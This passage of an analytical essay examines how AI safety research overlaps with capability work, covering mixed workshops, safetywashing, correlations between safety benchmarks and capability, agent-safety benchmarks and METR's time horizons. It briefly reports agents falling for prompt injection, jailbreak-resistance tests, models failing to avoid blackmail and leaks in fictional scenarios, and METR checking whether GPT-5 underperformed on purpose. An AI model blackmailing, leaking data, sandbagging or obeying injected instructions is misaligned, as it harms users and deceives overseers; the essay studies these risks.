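This is a convenience sample, and it is far too small to estimate the share of safety papers at any of these workshops. It includes only three papers from a programme chosen from 235 submissions. Authors might also be more likely to announce their paper's workshop when its name suits the paper.

The row for the multi-agent workshop is the most informative because its papers come from one list. GT-HarmBench, a benchmark that uses game theory to study safety risks, was on the same programme as AccelOpt, a self-improving agent system that speeds up the low-level code AI chips run. The title of the paper counted as both kinds describes organisations of AI agents as "More Effective but Less Aligned" than individual agents. Mixed venues seem well suited to this kind of result, since finding it requires measuring effectiveness and alignment together.

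Two of the papers are hard to classify. PostTrainBench tests whether agents can automate the later stages of training a language model. It counts as capabilities here, but someone worried about AI systems building their successors could use the score as a warning. GLEAN counts as safety, but a good way to verify an agent's work can also supply a reward for training a better agent. If these two papers were classified as both, the totals would be five safety, ten capabilities and three both.

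The rule also relies on how authors present their work, so it can't detect safety-washing.

A much better count of the second edition would take fairly little work. Bellamy's data set includes the titles and abstracts of ICML's workshop papers, so two people could independently classify all the papers from Agents in the Wild and report how often they disagreed. However, the organisers keep rejected submissions private, so an outsider still couldn't tell whether reviewers preferred one kind of paper or received more of it.

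### More specialised workshops

The workshop *AI Agents for Discovery in the Wild*, held at ACM CAIS in San Jose in May 2026, focused mainly on capabilities. It accepted 37 papers on agents that search through code, experiments and designs for something new. One of the oral papers used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, to improve the layout of code across very large computer systems. Another, Meta-Harness, searches automatically for a better harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

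Even so, the organisers mention in their call for papers that "human oversight matters" in these areas. ICLR's *Lifelong Agents* (2026), which was mainly about agents that keep learning after deployment, has "Aligning" in its subtitle and lists alignment with human values among its aims. These mentions may well be sincere, but they mean that counting words such as "oversight" and "alignment" in calls for papers would make the field look more focused on safety than it is.

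Failure Modes in Agentic AI comes closer to a safety-first workshop, although its central concern is reliability. Its organisers point out that a bad assumption at step 3 of an agent's work can spoil step 50, and that by step 200 the agent may have been wrong for a long time without detecting the error. They asked for the smallest setup that reliably makes an agent fail, a diagnosis based on the full record of its actions, and evidence about what a proposed fix does and does not improve. They also welcomed careful negative results.

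These requirements could make safety research much better grounded. Anyone proposing a safety method would have to show the failure it is meant to fix on a working agent, and other groups could repeat the test. The organisers also wanted authors to report how much a fix reduces capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika would want them to report capability gains too.

Safety and capability are especially hard to separate in work on reliability. If an agent must complete 100 steps without a mistake, gets each step right 99% of the time, and makes errors independently, it succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The more reliable agent makes fewer harmful mistakes per task, but it can also take on much longer tasks, and its owner has more reason to leave it unsupervised. A paper reporting this improvement would fit equally well at a workshop on failures and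 at one on discovery.

### The questions that do well in mixed company

Security, reliability and evaluation are all prominent in these programmes, perhaps because they are useful to people who disagree about much else. For example, safety researchers don't want agents that follow instructions from any web page they read, and companies would find such agents hard to sell.

At the first Agents in the Wild workshop, Jain's security talk, *Securing Agents in the Wild*, described a competition in which some teams attacked agents and others defended them, run with UC Berkeley and the computing company Lambda. In *ICLR 2026* (2026), Lambda reports more than 103,000 contests across 31 scenarios, in areas such as finance and healthcare. Every agent ran on the same language model and teams could change only the harness around it, so a team could not improve its defence by switching to a more capable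 model. This removes one common source of confusion between safety and capability, but another remains because a better harness may also make an agent better at ordinary tasks.

Jain also found that simple scoring methods often mistook safe refusals for successful attacks. For example, an attacker might ask an agent for a customer's password, and the agent might reply that it cannot share the password. A program that searches replies for the word "password" could record this refusal as a leak. If 10 of 100 attacks worked and the program also misread 20 refusals, it would report a success rate of 30%. A defender could improve its score just by teaching the agent to refuse in fewer words. This is a modest case of grounding, because a test against live opponents exposed a flaw in how researchers measured safety.

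Other safety questions are much less visible. The calls for Agents in the Wild, Failure Modes in Agentic AI and ICLR's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2025), a workshop on hallucination and reliability, do not list deliberate deception of developers by models, supervision of systems more able than their supervisors, or the mathematical theory of agents among their topics. Authors could submit work on all of these under a broad heading such as "safety and alignment", and some may have done so, but organisers could build a programme from these calls without including any.

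Work on the popular questions may not carry over to the neglected ones. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider tricks the agent. If a model is pursuing aims of its own, a filter that removes suspicious instructions from web pages will not help, because there are no such instructions to remove. In Ngo's terms, the popular questions are mostly about engineering and behaviour, and they include worst cases mainly where a human attacker creates them.

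These programmes are consistent with mixed venues narrowing the safety agenda, but they are weak evidence that the venues are responsible, because there are other explanations. Questions about deception or very capable systems are harder to test on current agents in time for a workshop deadline, and the people who study them have other places to meet. ICML 2026 itself had separate workshops on mechanistic interpretability and on technical AI governance. By deploying agents, companies would also have pushed researchers towards prompt injection and reliability even without mixed workshops.

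### Too many similar workshops

Neu and Paquette make a more practical criticism. Many of the proposals they received about agents overlapped in titles, aims and invited speakers, and the chairs accepted only a handful to leave space for other subjects.

Some of this overlap remained among the workshops that went ahead. Bengio was listed as a speaker at both Agents in the Wild and Failure Modes in Agentic AI at ICML. Song was a speaker at the first and an organiser of the second. In Rio, Song was an organiser of Agents in the Wild and was also due to speak that morning at *Agentic AI in the Wild*, the hallucination workshop. When a few people appear on so many programmes, their view of which problems matter can shape several agendas, and a new workshop may add fewer new contacts than its attendance suggests.

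Holding safety and capabilities workshops on the same day also limits mixing. Lifelong Agents ran at the same hours as Agents in the Wild, so a researcher interested mainly in more capable agents could easily spend the whole day at Lifelong Agents. Judging by the Harvard experiment with randomly assigned rooms, safety and capabilities researchers may have much less contact when their workshops are next door to each other than when they share a room.

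## Whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability

Researchers who never attend the same workshop may still try to raise scores on the same benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, describes how researchers rank models by their scores, often on a public leaderboard, and treat the top model as the state of the art.

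A popular benchmark influences what people work on by giving them a fixed target. Researchers can start trying to raise accuracy on an ethics test right away, while "make models more ethical" is hard to turn into a project. A benchmark also makes results comparable, so a reviewer can see that one method gained four points and another gained two. Whoever gains the most has a publishable result, even if the problem that motivated the test is as bad as before. Ren and colleagues add that common benchmarks affect where funding goes.

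Safety benchmarks are good for safety research if scores rise only when models get safer. If scores also rise when a company trains a larger model, safety researchers are competing with capabilities researchers at the same task, and their own research questions may shift. Ren and colleagues think this happened to scalable oversight, which they say increasingly refers to feedback that makes models better at mathematics. They cite only two papers for this, so it is more an observation than a measurement.

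They also doubt that good habits can prevent the drift. The researchers who first tested image models on corrupted pictures proposed scores that adjusted for a model's general ability, but later work moved to tests that track ability more closely.

### Where the word "safetywashing" came from

Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing" in a LessWrong post, *Safetywashing*, which shares its title with the later study. The term is modeled on greenwashing, in which companies misleadingly present themselves as environmentally friendly. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to present their projects as better for alignment than they were. The post's example was a company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter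 remembered hearing "safety-washing" while working on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl may not have been the first to use the term.

The term "safety washing" originally described how people and companies portray themselves. *beware safety washing*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists ways a company could do this, such as featuring its safety team in the media while giving the team little power. A commenter objected that outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people might use the term to attack anyone whose approach they disliked. For example, someone who found the arguments about extinction unconvincing and worked on preventing harm from existing systems could be accused of safety washing despite sincerely trying to make AI safer.

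Ren and colleagues made the accusation of safetywashing easier to test by tying it to measurement. They suggest it can happen because work by a well-known safety researcher counts as safety research by default, because a company wants good publicity, or because an applicant wants a grant. They give no figures on how often each happens.

### How to measure the overlap with capability

The method starts with a table of models and their scores on ordinary capability benchmarks. The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

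| Model | Maths | Reading | Coding | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 20 | −2.06 | 52 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 10 | −1.20 | 60 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 30 | −0.40 | 71 | 80 | 82 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 50 | 1.61 | 68 | 50 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 40 | 2.06 | 80 | 65 | 60 |

The first step is to standardise the maths, reading and coding scores, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. This means subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation. The maths scores have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model A's 40 becomes −1.41. Its reading and coding scores become −1.41 and −0.71.

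The next step is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that spreads the models out the most (the squares of the weights must add up to one). The weights are 0.62 for maths, 0.57 for reading and 0.54 for coding. Maths gets the largest weight because it correlates most strongly with the other two benchmarks. Model A's capability score is 0.62 × (−1.41) + 0.57 × (−1.41) + 0.54 × (−0.71) = −2.06. This one score per model accounts for about 85% of the variation in the three benchmarks. The equivalent in the real study is the general capabilities component.

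The final step is to compare the capability scores with each safety benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The ethics quiz ranks the models in the same order as the capability scores except that C and D are swapped, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), S is 22 and the correlation is −0.1. For avoiding flattery, S is 38 and the correlation is −0.9.

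A company that replaced model A with model E could announce a 28-point gain on the ethics quiz without doing any safety work, but it would have to report a 30-point drop on avoiding flattery.

Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They analysed 26 chat models, fine-tuned to follow instructions, separately from 27 base models without this training. The general capabilities component explained about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.

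They also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. They estimated unpublished compute figures as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² calculations. Compute is a useful check because it doesn't depend on which capability benchmarks they picked. For base models, the correlation between compute and the capability score was about 0.96.

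### Results for the models of 2024

The table gives a selection of their results for chat models. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that higher always means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used for scalable oversight | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
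| ANLI | Reasoning about text, with items chosen to fool older models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used for scalable oversight | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
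| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the text doesn't settle the answer | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

As a reference point for a high correlation, Ren and colleagues note that two of their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated at least that strongly with general capability. The researchers treated correlations below 0.40 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

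This does not mean that half of safety research is capabilities research, because the study covered areas with well-established benchmarks and left out others, such as transparency and detecting hidden backdoors. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), by study co-author adamk and several others, also explains that the study looked at benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise. It excluded diagnostic tests, which measure whether a model has reached some threshold of capability.

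A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to how its scores correlated with capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS mostly tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it does. On BBQ, the correlation was −0.37 for ambiguous questions and 0.77 for unambiguous ones. BBQ includes the unambiguous questions for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric. In image recognition, scores on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to pictures that an attacker had deliberately altered had a correlation of −0.42.

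WMDP's correlation with capability is −0.88, so it tracks capability even more closely than ETHICS does, though in the opposite direction. This is unsurprising, since WMDP is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, and it measures little besides capability. But a company can't raise its score just by training a larger model, so WMDP is hard to use for safety-washing. A benchmark can therefore overlap heavily with capability without being susceptible to safety-washing, and a developer who only wants to avoid safety-washing can use one that correlates negatively.

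### Objections to the correlations

Readers of adamk's forum summary raised several objections. One reader, nostalgebraist, asked what the study meant by a benchmark's "slope", which it mentioned but did not define. If five models, in order of capability, scored 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.4 and 70.5 on a safety test, the correlation between capability and score would be 1. But no company would advertise a gain of 0.4 points, and a safety method that added ten points would stand out. If the scores ran from 30 to 90, the correlation would be the same, but the risk of safety-washing would be much greater.

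adamk largely agreed. The team had used correlations to have one standard measure across benchmarks, and adamk accepted that the spread of scores between models would have been a more natural way to make the point about slope. Anyone using these results to choose a benchmark should look at both.

Another commenter, shash42, argued that the correlations might reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training, so safety scores could rise alongside capability even if capability did nothing to improve them. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with a lot of safety training.

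adamk replied that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal link, and that the method makes most sense for models trained with similar techniques, or even from the same family. The results for base models offer a partial check, because developers usually add most safety training after the base model is finished. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 for TruthfulQA among base models, compared with 0.81 among chat models. Later safety training therefore can't explain most of that correlation, although differences in the original training data might explain some of it.

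shash42 also predicted that if developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, benchmarks such as WMDP would begin to correlate positively with capability. There is now an example of how this could happen. When Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 1,000 WMDP questions, it refused to answer 666 of them. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so a capable model would look as if it lacked much of the knowledge. A successful safety technique that every leading company adopts can thus make a benchmark look like a measure of capability. adamk and colleagues would welcome this, since their ideal is a way of training models that makes as many safety properties as possible improve with scale.

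Some researchers argue that safety research should focus on problems that scale won't solve, because capabilities researchers will deal with the others anyway. One objection is that a property can improve with scale and still matter a great deal. Suppose larger models avoid deleting a user's files in 99% of risky situations, up from 90%. Safety could correlate perfectly with capability, but if people use the larger models a hundred times as often, they will lose ten times as many files. A correlation shows how models rank, but not whether the best of them is safe enough or will become so in time.

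Ren and colleagues address a related argument, that alignment still matters because rare and dangerous failures will persist in more capable models. They reply that if so, the usual alignment benchmarks don't capture those failures. This is a good reason to build better benchmarks rather than to stop working on alignment. Their advice is strongest when the benchmark measures the problem, someone else has a commercial reason to fix it, and the trend is likely to continue.

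The correlations may also change without any new safety technique. adamk and colleagues noted that TruthfulQA had seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and thought it reasonable to expect that sycophancy would also become more closely tied to scale as models improved. A result from 2024 is therefore weak evidence of a benchmark's usefulness today, and Ren and colleagues recommended regular reassessment.

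### Newer chat models

Desai and colleagues provide the broadest later comparison, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks, either because the best models scored barely higher than middling ones or because the results seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. They grouped benchmarks by subject and tested whether those meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order, rather than calculating a general capabilities component.

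Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. This broadly supports the earlier study, but in a related comparison, their average absolute correlation was only 0.04 higher with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other kinds of safety. The difference was 0.06 among models released from October 2024 onwards, so the overlap persists in newer models.

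A benchmark labeled as a test of bias can measure reasoning ability instead. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks, in both older and newer models. BBQ was also the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

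Refusal benchmarks provide the clearest evidence that some safety benchmarks measure something besides capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so their scores on the two kinds of benchmark had a correlation of −0.42. OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusals, fitted much better with similar benchmarks than with any type of capability benchmark. A developer who reports only refusals of harmful requests can raise the score by making the model refuse more requests in general. This misleads people in a different way from raising a score by training a larger model.

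However, a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored by a language model tended to produce similar rankings, and that sharing this scoring method predicted similarity better than sharing a subject did. Some of the variation in scores that looks independent of capability may therefore come from the scoring method.

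Even a test that measures a distinct kind of behaviour may be a poor measure of harm. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. Without that distinction, a model that makes one rude remark could receive the same score as one that helps with one serious crime. The reviewers also warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm people suffer.

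### Safety benchmarks for agents

Agents make the comparison harder because refusing a harmful task and failing at it can look the same. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They found that the overlap between safety and capability scores depends heavily on how one calculates the safety score.

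In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Models' F1 scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their MMLU scores. Their specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

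A more basic flaw is that a program can also get a high F1 by labeling every record unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this program would catch all the unsafe ones and be right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily reflect safety or capability.

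Small samples also produced misleading correlations. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models but 0.16 among 20. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between doing well on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their strongest correlations are unlikely to be flukes, but small differences between benchmarks could be.

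Capability also correlated differently with different behaviours. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40 models, though the uncertainty was large enough that the change could be due to chance.

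The best evidence in this study for a safety property separate from capability is the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, measured across 19 models after adjusting for the knowledge tests. The two should agree, because both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. However, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the adjustment may not fully account for capability, since knowledge tests may miss skills that agents need, such as planning and using tools.

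Benchmarks for different dangers agree much less. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 for identical rankings, 0 for no agreement), was 0.10, about what chance would produce. If one general capability drove all four scores, the rankings should have been much more alike, or reversed.

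That figure may be unreliable. On InjecAgent, which tests whether agents fall for prompt injection, 10 of the 12 models had an attack success rate of zero, so the benchmark could hardly rank them. AgentDojo tests the same weakness, yet Li and colleagues report that every attack on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded there. They defend this result by noting that the models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a scoring error affecting every workplace would produce the same consistency, so the result needs checking before anyone concludes that the two models are so vulnerable.

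Li and colleagues also catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that 24 reported only safety, not whether the agent could do useful work. Such a benchmark may score an agent as safe because it can't operate an email program and so can't send a fraudulent email. Its successor could then score worse only because it can use email, even if it refuses harmful requests just as often.

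## Agent tests built to assess risk and used to show progress

Some safety researchers deliberately measure capability. An agent that can do weeks of AI research alone could cause much more damage if its developers lost control of it, so these researchers want to know how close current models are to doing that. A test of dangerous capabilities should correlate strongly with general capability, although such a correlation would be a flaw in a benchmark meant to measure safety. A high score on one of these tests may impress customers as well as alarm safety researchers.

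Suppose a safety group writes a task in which an agent must find a fault in a program that trains language models. A developer runs the task on a new model, and the model succeeds. The company's safety staff record a warning, its marketing staff put the score in the launch announcement, and its engineers collect thousands of similar tasks to train the next model. Outsiders can often document everything up to the announcement, but training usually happens in private, so people who claim that a test became a training target tend to be inferring it from which abilities improved.

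### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement of this kind is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in March 2025. METR's capabilities work aims to predict and measure abilities that could lead to people losing control of AI systems, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human times.

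If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and b equal to 1 has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time. But of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon alone is therefore little help in judging whether GPT-5 can do a particular dangerous task.

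The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised, and agents usually complete the same tasks several times faster. METR compares agents with people new to a project, such as freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the code.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes without any change to the model. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

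### Measuring the newest models

Time horizons are least certain for the most capable models, which matter most for risk. The enlarged task set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

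METR's time horizon trend is more certain than any individual horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times, about as large as the differences between people, could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

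However, the same proportional gain in time horizon is harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A developer could therefore announce a tenfold gain for going from three minutes to 30, even though this is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, which is also a tenfold gain.

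METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that are harder to score. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results help assess risk, because an AI system that can't identify which experiments are worth doing will be less able to automate research. However, they are much less likely to appear on a widely shared chart.

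Time horizons may differ again on ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as evidence against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and the extrapolations estimate each model's horizon from a separate index of general capability.

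### How forecasters, investors and developers use the scores

METR treats capability scores as one part of a risk assessment. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist. The answers made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

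People usually share the chart without this context. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers. The article also quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

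Forecasters rely heavily on METR's time-horizon benchmark. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. After the January update, *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and took this to suggest a median of three years until AGI. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Such forecasts can quickly become outdated. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she had decided that this was much too low.

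Investors also use the trend. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital cited it in an essay arguing that AGI had in practice arrived. It is much harder to establish that the chart brought AI companies additional investment, because they could also show investors rapidly growing revenue.

Developers put scores from hard tests in their launch material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI can use the ExploitBench score to sell the model to companies that defend software, but the score is also a reason to worry about what criminals could do with the model.

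### Other tests that served both purposes

SWE-bench moved in the opposite direction, from capabilities research to safety. In 2024 OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, wanted to use SWE-bench's software bugs to measure how well models could act autonomously. Many of the tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct solutions, so the team risked underestimating the danger. The team and SWE-bench's creators had software developers check 1,699 tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33% on the new one. The changes made the risk assessment more accurate and gave AI developers a better test to compete on. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of launch announcements, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

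The same team built MLE-bench from 75 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, partly to track whether agents could speed up AI research, and made the code public. In 2025, researchers at Meta used an easier subset to develop better research agents, raising the share of competitions in which the agents won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. These capabilities researchers used a risk team's test as a target, although they improved the software around the model and did not train the model itself.

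Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, is a set of about 2,500 difficult academic questions rather than an agent task. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI made it because models had nearly mastered older exams, and they hoped the new one would give scientists and policymakers a common reference point. Writing an exam doesn't make any model more capable, so it wasn't the kind of capabilities externality that Hendrycks, the center's director, had warned about. But it did give developers a score to advertise. xAI, which Hendrycks advises, featured Grok 4's score prominently when it launched the model.

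FrontierMath led to a dispute over who pays for such tests. The research group Epoch AI published the benchmark in November 2024, and in December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the group should have insisted on being more open. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was withholding some problems from OpenAI as a check.

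When Epoch tested the public version of o3, released in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the benchmark's problems. This lower score doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the benchmark, because the public version was a different model and the earlier one may have used more computing power. OpenAI is known to have funded the benchmark and had access to its problems, but no training on them has been documented. Even so, an agreement that outsiders can't verify is a poor basis for trusting a headline score.

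Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), who had both worked on MLE-bench, later built *TasteVal* to test models' research judgement. This ability matters for several companies' safety frameworks because it could help automate AI research. *TasteVal* gives models eight open-ended research problems. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out, so being good at coding doesn't raise the score. If the best human expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

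Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing time they used, has doubled every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. People would quote the first trend whether they wanted to warn about risk or raise money.

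The choice also affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation. The tasks are small and easy to score, and hiding the scoring method from two models roughly halved their multipliers, though with only four tasks this drop could be due to chance.

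### From a score to a training target

A developer could train a model on a test's own tasks, which would make the score misleading, or on many similar tasks, which would make the model better at that kind of work. Secret tasks help to detect only training on the test's own tasks. If a model solves 90% of the public tasks but 50% of equally hard secret ones, it has probably seen the public ones before, whereas training on similar tasks would raise its scores on both sets.

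There is good evidence that companies train for the general kinds of work these tests cover. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch notes that developers had explicitly targeted both areas, where a computer can check answers and so supply a reward for reinforcement learning. Evaluators also like automatic checking because it makes scoring inexpensive and consistent, so a well-made agent test needs little change to become a training environment.

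But this doesn't mean safety groups led developers to those areas. Companies can sell programming agents, and engineers would have noticed without METR's help that code is easy to check. Showing that a test changed a training plan would require internal documents or statements from the people who made the plan.

Developers may have had no target comparable to TasteVal before. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the leading companies may not yet be training directly for experimental judgement, in which case progress could speed up once they do. A published measure of that judgement could make it easier for them to start.

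Evaluators can also make agents more capable while testing them. An evaluator who uses a poor setup will underestimate the risk, so METR chooses the software around each model and fixes avoidable failures on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a setup that made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of going idle. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before and it cost 53% more, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. Finding such a setup is capabilities research by most definitions, even if the purpose is to learn how dangerous the model could be.

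### Whether to publish

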